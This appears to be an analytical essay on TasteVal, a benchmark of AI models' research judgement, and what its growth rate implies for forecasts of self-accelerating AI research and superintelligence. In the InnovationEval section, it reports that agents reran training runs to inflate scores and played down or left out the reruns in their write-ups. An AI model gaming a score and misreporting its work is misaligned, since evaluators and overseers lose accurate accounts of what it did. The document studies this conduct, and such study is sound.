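Most of these problems would leave the doubling time unchanged if they affected every model equally. Jaffe and Sherburn identify four features that could bias the growth rate, two upward and two downward.

Research taste as a whole would be growing more slowly than the trend if problem selection is improving more slowly than experimental taste. Its growth would also slow if models are using up the gains available from tuning and combining known methods. The novelty labels give some support to this second concern, but they are equally consistent with a test that never required new methods.

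Jaffe and Sherburn think it likely that models are improving faster at using many processors at once than at using one for longer, but they have not measured this. They also suggest that AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically for experimental taste. If taste has improved only as a by-product of general progress, training for it directly could make it improve faster.

That last possibility could also make the test less reliable. TasteVal consists of problems that can be scored quickly, cheaply and accurately, and these are the easiest to use for training. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept their tasks private, which stops models from learning the answers, but a company could write thousands of similar tasks and train on them. Its models might then improve very quickly on TasteVal while their judgement about slow, ambiguous or very large experiments improved much less.

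## What whole research projects and company measurements show

If models are worse at slow, ambiguous research than their TasteVal scores suggest, the difference should appear when they carry out a whole project. Two groups tested this in 2026 and found that leading models fell far short of what human researchers had achieved on the same problems. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic that year suggested that AI was speeding up research inside both companies. These findings are compatible, because a company's research can speed up without any improvement in its models' judgement.

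### Answering the question of an unpublished paper

In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent has to answer the central question of a paper that is not yet public, without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports two of these evaluations, which used papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a prediction model's input data no longer resembles its training data.

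The agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question. It had $3,000 for model fees, a separate budget for graphics processors, and internet access. It did all the engineering without human help, and the directions it proposed closely resembled those the authors had taken. But the authors gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The logs suggest that the agent's judgement failed after it had found promising directions. It tested its hypotheses on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped the ones that seemed to fail. Tests this small can easily eliminate a good idea. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and the agent tests the old and new methods on 50 examples each. The new method will look no better than the old one about 30% of the time. With 2,000 examples each, this would almost never happen. The agent's final papers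 presented negative results from undersized tests as substantive findings.

The agent gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach. It was instructed to get AI reviews of its drafts, and over dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

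The researchers disagree about the cause, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had become locked into early beliefs. A fresh copy that took over halfway might do much better if the agents were locked in, but it wouldn't help if they had no better ideas.

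Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own methods. Conference reviews are noisy even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

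Noise and bias are unlikely to explain scores this low, though, especially since the agent's own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not specific to Opus 4.8 or the software it ran in.

Opus 4.8 came close to the experts on TasteVal, which supplies the data and the measure of success. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself what data would count as evidence and when it had answered the question, and it made many of its worst mistakes in those decisions.

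The human standard was also higher than in TasteVal, because the researchers had worked on their questions for months, whereas TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of computing time. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, and many would probably also have written a paper that deserved rejection. So Opus 4.8 could not replace a good research team on these questions, but it might still compare well with a single expert under the same conditions. The result is also dated, because Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal is 2.7 times Opus 4.8's.

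### Rediscovering a method that worked

Epoch AI's InnovationEval scores research by measured gains instead of reviewers' opinions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents, based on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

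By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This makes it more plausible that TasteVal's clean scoring hides weaknesses in how models handle chance. But the agents knew that the reruns would inflate their scores, so the problem here may have been dishonesty more than a lack of understanding.

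Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, which gave them an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but that method did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and dropped it after several negative results. It may have attributed the effects of its own mistakes to the method, a risk that one of Owen's interviewees raised in 2024.

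Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. A model with excellent taste could therefore do badly on their test if it implemented ideas unreliably. TasteVal reduces this problem by giving every model the same coding agent.

It is also unclear how well people would do on InnovationEval. Owen and Bye chose SDPO after it had succeeded, while many other human projects produce little or no gain and never become papers. If one project in ten does as well as SDPO, nine out of ten human teams would fail the test too. The test can therefore show that the models didn't match a successful human project, but not how they compare with a typical researcher. Because it is built around a single method, it also gives only a rough idea of how models would do on others.

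Agents have done much better when they could raise a score by adjusting familiar things. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 processor hours to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's overall score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's researchers had used more than 200,000 processor hours comparing datasets and running experiments to reach 58.8%. The agent could build on what they had learned, so the difference in hours doesn't show that it was 18 times as efficient.

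Some of these successes depend heavily on repetition. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents tried to reduce the steps needed to train a small language model. After about 10,000 runs, the best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. A 2% gain from that many runs could be due more to persistence than to taste. A month earlier, METR (2026) had counted four official speedrun records credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

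The agents in InnovationEval also had a score to improve, so a clear score isn't enough to make agents succeed. The results more likely differ because the baseline in InnovationEval was already strong and the goal was a new method. InnovationEval is therefore evidence about a skill that TasteVal's tasks didn't require, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one attempt to match one paper.

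### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to the September edition, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judged success, and sessions with an uncertain outcome didn't count. This may have excluded many of the tasks that require the most judgement.

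The rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories, which were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building.

A shift in the kinds of tasks that researchers delegate can therefore change the overall success rate even if the agents don't improve. At the rates above, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time if a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for running models, and 52% of the time if half were monitoring. The use of agents for monitoring increased notably in OpenAI's September data, and the company warns that such changes may explain part of the gain. The overall rate could also understate the agents' improvement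 if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents get better.

A success rate of this kind is also weak evidence about taste, because a researcher has already decided that the task is worth doing. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That planning could still have mattered, since a decision to cancel an expensive experiment takes only one sentence. But OpenAI said that people still set its priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

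The November report includes researchers' accounts of where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said all of its main ideas came from people. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

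These accounts suggest that AI was starting to contribute to research judgement by late 2026, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributed. People may overstate their own part in a joint idea, and researchers named only the ideas they considered central. Some researchers said that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

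OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If a team with agents and 70% of its computing power is as well off as a team with all of it but no agents, having the agents is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That figure includes help with coding as well as advice on what to try, so the part due to taste is probably smaller. The question was also hypothetical.

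### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR measured the results of a company's research as a whole. It examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length on his blog, thezvi.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also had about 15 interviews, staff surveys, and records of training methods and computing power. Based on all of this evidence, it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is METR's judgement,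 not a confidence interval.

The figure depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier technical document for Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest models, put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

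METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. If Anthropic's normal pace were a quarter faster than its pace in the earlier period, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that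 the removals made METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR contradicted Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

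METR gave much less weight to what staff said about their own productivity. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of the whole company and research depended only on labour, progress would have sped up far more than twofold. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of how much AI helps them.

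### Why faster progress need not come from better taste

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, although it considers that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, without AI Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But AI can speed up research by writing code, answering technical questions or keeping experiments running, as well as by choosing better experiments.

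Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's pace of progress is

pace = √(L × C × T)

where L is research labour, including the work of coding agents, C is computing power for experiments, and T is taste. The pace doubles if the product of the three quadruples. This could happen if agents quadrupled the company's effective labour and taste stayed the same. It could also happen if taste quadrupled and labour stayed the same, or if both doubled. METR's index would show the same acceleration each time.

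Coding alone may explain much of the change. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. All of Kwa's economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In the illustration above, doubling L raises the pace by a factor of 1.4, and quadrupling it accounts for the whole twofold acceleration. However, Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

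Staff also told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, which suggests that it provides assistance more than independent judgement. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Some acceleration may also come from better training methods that people developed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI's help with research probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

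Taste can also improve quickly without speeding up a company's research. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 on TasteVal in December 2025, and a researcher as good as the TasteVal experts would usually have been right to overrule it. If scores doubled every three months, models would take about five and a half months to get from there to the experts' level. Their advice might change few decisions in the meantime, although even a poor adviser occasionally suggests something that an expert has missed. The same doubling in taste could therefore matter much more after models surpass a company's researchers than before.

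Faster progress also becomes visible only after a company has built a model with the new capabilities, as METR points out. If models had started giving much better research advice in September 2026, an index that ended in October would barely have changed. METR's finding is therefore compatible with fast growth in taste, but it would have been much the same if taste had hardly improved.

### Where the findings conflict

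The clearest disagreement about acceleration is between OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be an acceleration of about 17%, far less than Anthropic's 90%, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily.

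Different baselines may explain part of the gap. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI figure is easiest to compare with the leading models of all companies over a period when progress was already fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If so, a forecaster should not assume that every company using AI for research will double its pace.

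Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Both analyses could therefore be right about training compute and still differ on how much AI contributed to the acceleration. The redactions make it hard for anyone outside Anthropic to settle this.

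Real tasks also seem much harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. This is partly because experts finish familiar work faster than the people whose times set the benchmark scale. Naam also finds that this 80% task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than forecasts implied. This conflicts with forecasts that treat benchmark growth as growth in real work, but not with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks.

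TasteVal's results are in some tension with what OpenAI's researchers report. According to TechRadar, the company's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, the skills on which TasteVal's best models beat its experts. But OpenAI's researchers may be better than those experts, work on larger experiments, and know things about their projects that an agent doesn't. Their complaints may also be about older models. Telling which explanation matters most would require a test that gives both groups the same decisions.

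These results don't contradict TasteVal's doubling time. Kirgis and colleagues tested models from one short period, and the newer models in InnovationEval had probably seen the answer, so neither study can give a growth rate. Owen and Bye do say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Both groups plan to repeat their tests, which could show whether judgement on whole projects is improving as quickly as on TasteVal.

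## What happens when the score is put into forecasting models

Takeoff models need a figure for how fast taste improves as AI systems become more capable in general. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this figure from TasteVal and tried it in two existing models. In one, the median arrival date of superintelligence became about a year and a half earlier. In the other, if a company had automated all of its AI research, that research could keep speeding itself up without extra computing power. They call both results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

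Both calculations use only the rate at which taste improves, so neither result depends on Opus 5.5's lead over the human experts.

### How taste can speed up its own improvement

The models include a loop in which a more capable AI system has better taste, so it gets more out of each experiment. More productive experiments lead to better training methods, which produce an even more capable system from the same computing power.

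Many technologies have loops like this without progress getting ever faster. Better computers help engineers design the next computers, for example, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising while staff and computing power stay fixed.

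Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let T be the taste that guides its experiments. With a fixed capacity for running experiments,

growth rate of S = k × T / S^β

Here k is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its efficiency needs twice as much research effort to keep up the same growth rate. Taste rises with efficiency, because a more efficient company trains more capable models:

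T = S^m

The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles each time efficiency doubles. Together, the two equations give

growth rate of S = k × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If β is 1, m is 1.2, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1 months. In the equations, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, although real systems would reach physical limits first. If m is 0.8 instead, the second doubling takes almost 14 months and the third almost 16, so progress slows unless the company adds staff or computing power.

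The AI Futures Model, the first of the two models Jaffe and Sherburn used, has equations of this form. Its makers call the case where m exceeds β a "taste-only singularity" because taste alone then accelerates progress, without better coding or more computing power.

A company could pass this test now and fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, which would cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose half of the compute used in training goes to a step that AI can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for everything else, overall efficiency would only double. If a company fails the test, AI could still make research progress much faster than people would manage alone.

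### Taste per point of general capability

Both calculations need the growth of taste per ECI point rather than per month. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). At the leading models' recent pace of about 14 points a year, 4.6 points is roughly four months of progress. The evidence for a change in the trend is still strong, though weaker than when they plotted the multiplier against release dates. Only about 3 in 1,000 artificial series without a break had a peak as high as the real one.

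To find m, a forecaster also needs to know how many ECI points a doubling of efficiency adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power, or about 4.5 points per doubling (6.5 × ln 2). They assume that better software has the same effect as more computing power. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, m is 4.5/4.6, or about 0.98, so taste doubles almost as often as efficiency does.

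The table gives m for several rates. The last column is the growth in taste per ECI point, calculated as ln 2 divided by the number of points. A value of 0.15 means growth of roughly 15%.

| Rate | ECI points per doubling of taste | m | Growth in taste per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, fast end of the interval | 3.1 | 1.45 | 0.224 |
| TasteVal, best estimate | 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.151 |
| Kokotajlo's parameters, August 2026 | about 8 | 0.56 | 0.087 |
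| TasteVal, slow end of the interval | 8.8 | 0.51 | 0.079 |
| TasteVal, before GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | 0.29 | 0.044 |

If β is 1, progress would be self-sustaining at the fast end of the interval, just short of self-sustaining at the best estimate, and far short of it at the slow end.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses this model for its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) divides the process into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI systems come to match the best human researcher's taste. In the third, they improve themselves without human help, possibly until they become superintelligent. The group defines a superintelligent system as one whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the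 best humans' lead over the median professional.

Taste matters most after the first stage, when experiments limit progress more than coding does. The model treats a company's taste as the average taste of the researchers who still contribute. AI therefore has little effect at first, when it replaces only the researchers with the worst judgement, and a much larger effect once everybody follows its advice.

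Jaffe and Sherburn started from the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, was using on 16 August 2026. These are ranges of plausible values, and each of 10,000 simulations draws its own values from them. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the rate of improvement in taste from about 8 ECI points per doubling to 4.6.

| Result | About 8 points per doubling | 4.6 points per doubling |
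|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Simulations with superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |

The percentages are shares of simulations, so they are only as reliable as the equations and the ranges that Kokotajlo chose. The date moves less than the first row might suggest. Coding has to be automated first, and faster growth in taste does little to bring that forward. Simulations without a taste-only singularity can also reach superintelligence quickly, because the company's computing power keeps growing.

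The calculation assumes that taste grows as fast in research at leading AI companies as it does on TasteVal. The previous sections gave reasons to doubt this. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the recent rate will continue throughout the forecast. They have observed about three doublings at that rate, or roughly 14 ECI points.

Their third assumption is that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as problem selection, improve as fast as the part they did. If overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and problem selection, doubling only one of them multiplies overall taste by 1.4. In that case, overall taste would double every 6.1 ECI points if problem selection improved half as fast as experimental taste, and every 9.2 points if problem selection didn't improve at all. The 9.2-point doubling is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed before TasteVal. The two skills may not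 combine this way, but the example shows that the third assumption could account for the whole change in the forecast.

The measurement is also compatible with Kokotajlo's original figure of 8, which lies inside the interval of 3.1 to 8.8. But 8 is near the slow end, about 1.7 standard errors from the best estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the data favour a faster rate. Jaffe and Sherburn report results only for the best estimate. At 8.8 points per doubling, taste would improve slightly more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed, so the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity would be no higher than his 51%.

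Even before TasteVal, people using this model disagreed about how likely a taste-only singularity was. Eli Lifland, another of its makers, had chosen parameters that gave 38%. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, only some parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland put his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff, the part that depends most on taste, than on the date when coding would be automated.

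Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead also supported the design of TasteVal. Their involvement may help explain why its main measure fits their model so well. It also means the agreement between the test's definition of taste and the model's is not independent support for that definition.

The starting point may already be out of date. The AI Futures Project reported in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and on 10 November it published another update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Repeating the calculation with newer parameters could produce a smaller change, because those parameters might already include some of the acceleration.

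### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask how much a gain in capability has to help research before progress can sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the factor linking efficiency to the ECI, used above to calculate m. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so r is 1, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 in the earlier equations. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154.

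Suppose a company doubles its software efficiency and gains 4.5 ECI points. If r is 1, it now needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The 4.5 points provide exactly that doubling if each one adds 0.154 to the natural logarithm of research effort. If each point added more than that, progress would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual effect from one company's experience. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the 15% the condition requires.

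They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' output is only one part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent effect would be ln 4 / 8, or 0.173 per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

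They left research taste to future work. In their model, AI helps research only by supplying researchers, and a more capable system makes each unit of computing power spent running those researchers more productive. They estimate this gain, measured by the parameter γ, at 0.15 to 0.3, or roughly 15% to 30% per ECI point. The estimate relies on 2023 research into how far computing power used to run a model can replace computing power used to train it.

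Jaffe and Sherburn add taste as a second way for AI to help. On TasteVal, one ECI point raises taste by ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151, which has the same effect as 15% more computing power for experiments. Taste alone would nearly meet the threshold of 0.154 if experiments made up the whole research budget, but they are only part of it.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company divides its budget efficiently. In that case, the benefit of a little more of any input is proportional to its share of spending. If experiments take 40% of the budget, 10% more computing power for experiments adds about 4% to research effort. The combined effect of one ECI point is therefore

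e = γ × A + 0.151 × X

where A is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and X is the share that goes on experiments directed by AI. If experiments take 60% of spending but people still direct half of them, X is only 0.3 and taste contributes about 0.045.

In their main calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that AI directs every experiment and that the company spends nothing on human researchers, so A and X add up to 1. If 95% of spending goes on experiments, taste contributes 0.143, and γ has to be at least 0.21 for the remaining 5% to make up the difference. If AI researchers take a larger share, a lower γ is enough. They therefore conclude that progress is self-sustaining for almost any split of spending if γ is above 0.21, as it is in most of the range of 0.15 to 0.3.

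Spending on human researchers adds nothing to e, because people don't become more capable when the ECI rises. If a third of spending goes to them, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range for γ. If experiments take more than about 30% of spending, progress isn't self-sustaining even when γ is 0.3. A one-third share for researchers is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about that much of the cost of training AI models.

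The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of the TasteVal interval. It gives the value γ must exceed, so any figure above 0.3 lies outside the range Cunningham and colleagues consider likely.

| Division of research spending | Taste doubles every 3.1 points | Every 4.6 points | Every 8.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on AI researchers, half on experiments | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| A quarter on AI researchers, three-quarters on experiments | any value | 0.16 | 0.38 |
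| A third each on human researchers, AI researchers and experiments | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

With full automation, self-sustaining progress is almost certain in this model at the fast end of the interval. At the slow end, a company that spends three-quarters of its budget on experiments would fail the test for every plausible γ. In the last row, self-sustaining progress is possible only at the fast end.

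Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. If capable AI researchers achieve more partly because they choose better experiments, the formula counts part of that benefit twice. A forecaster also can't add 0.151 to the earlier estimate of 0.09 and conclude that progress is far above the threshold. The 0.09 is an estimate of everything AI contributed, including any help with choosing experiments, and the 0.151 still has to be multiplied by a share of spending.

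### Inputs that TasteVal can't supply

TasteVal's result is only one input to each calculation, and the other inputs can change the answer about as much. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency besides the threefold one, ranging from 2.5 times for the initial training of large models to ten times for the whole training process. If research effort still triples, tenfold growth in efficiency makes r equal to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold for e falls from 0.154 to 0.073. The old estimate of 0.09 would then exceed the threshold without any new evidence about taste. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the threshold rises to 0.18. The lowest and highest thresholds differ by a factor of 2.5, nearly as much as the ends of TasteVal's interval, which differ by a factor of 2.8.

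Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort were growing fivefold each year while efficiency still tripled, r would fall to 0.68 and the threshold would rise to about 0.23. Taste growth would fall just short of that threshold even if it were at the fast end of the interval and taste multiplied all research effort.

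The same measurement has a much larger effect in the AI Futures Model than in the other model, and different assumptions about r probably explain much of the contrast. About half of Kokotajlo's simulations with the AI Futures Model had a taste-only singularity at 8 points per doubling. If 4.5 ECI points are worth a doubling of efficiency in that model too, m was about 0.56, so β must often have been below 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a β of 1. In the AI Futures Model, better taste also multiplies research effort as a whole, whereas in Jaffe and Sherburn's extension of the other model it multiplies only the computing power for experiments.

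AI companies could supply several of the missing numbers. There is almost no public data on how much of their research spending goes on running AI models, and little on how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show how much doubling taste is worth, since taste acts like extra computing power.

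## How much one evaluation should move a forecaster

A forecaster who puts TasteVal's 4.6 ECI points per doubling straight into a takeoff model gives no weight to the earlier estimate of about 8. A forecaster who had reasons for the earlier estimate should usually choose a value between the two. How far to move depends on how surprising the result was and how closely the test resembles real research.

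### The updating rule

A result should move a forecast by how much more likely it was under one view than under another. With two competing views, Bayes' theorem turns this into a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if one view is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is right.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that taste is improving quickly in research at leading AI companies, and a 70% chance that it is improving slowly. She thinks a test like TasteVal would show a doubling time under five months 60% of the time if taste is improving quickly, and 20% of the time if it is improving slowly. If the test does show this, the likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds of quick improvement go from 3:7 to 9:7, and her probability rises from 30% to 56%.

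A colleague also starts at 30% but believes that models improve quickly on any test with clean, fast scoring, whatever happens in real research. He gives the same result a 45% chance under the slow view, so his likelihood ratio is only 1.33 and he moves to 36%. Someone who accepted the ratio of 3 but had already given the fast view 90% would move to 96%. Both forecasts change little because both people largely expected the result.

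How a result reaches the forecaster also matters, because striking results get more publicity than dull ones. If four groups had each run such a test and only the fastest result made the news, the reported result would have a 97% chance of being fast under the fast view and a 59% chance under the slow one, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.7. This is probably a small problem for TasteVal, since Jaffe and Sherburn knew of no other benchmark that scores taste against actual outcomes and separates it from implementation.

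### A worked update

The same rule applies to a quantity that could take any value, such as the number of ECI points needed to double taste in research at leading AI companies. A logarithmic scale suits this quantity because it puts 4 and 16 equally far from 8. Below, "spread" means the standard deviation of its natural logarithm.

Suppose a forecaster's median before TasteVal was 8, as in Kokotajlo's August parameters, with a spread of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. The forecaster would then see roughly two chances in three that the true figure lies between 4.9 and 13.2. The spread is illustrative and does not come from Kokotajlo.

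The measurement's spread comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8. On a log scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the spread is ln(8.8/3.1)/3.92, or about 0.27. The interval extends further on the slow side, which a single number for the spread doesn't capture.

The new median is then

8 × (4.6/8)^w, with w = p² / (p² + s² + t²)

Here p is the spread of the forecaster's earlier belief, s is the spread of the measurement, and t is the spread for transfer, meaning how far the rate in real research might differ from the rate on TasteVal. The weight w ranges from 0, for a forecaster who ignores the test, to 1, for one who adopts its result outright.

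A forecaster who takes TasteVal at face value sets t to 0. The weight is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.073), or 0.77, and the median falls from 8 to about 5.2. With a t of 0.7, the weight is 0.31 and the median falls to about 6.7. At 14 ECI points a year, the fall from 8 to 6.7 shortens the doubling time from about seven months to a little under six.

A t of 0.7 gives about a two-in-three chance that the real rate is within a factor of two of the measured one. This spread is also illustrative, but a single omission could cause an error that large. For instance, if problem selection isn't improving at all, the real rate could be 9.2 points per doubling instead of 4.6.

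The table gives the new median for other choices, with the measurement's spread fixed at 0.27.

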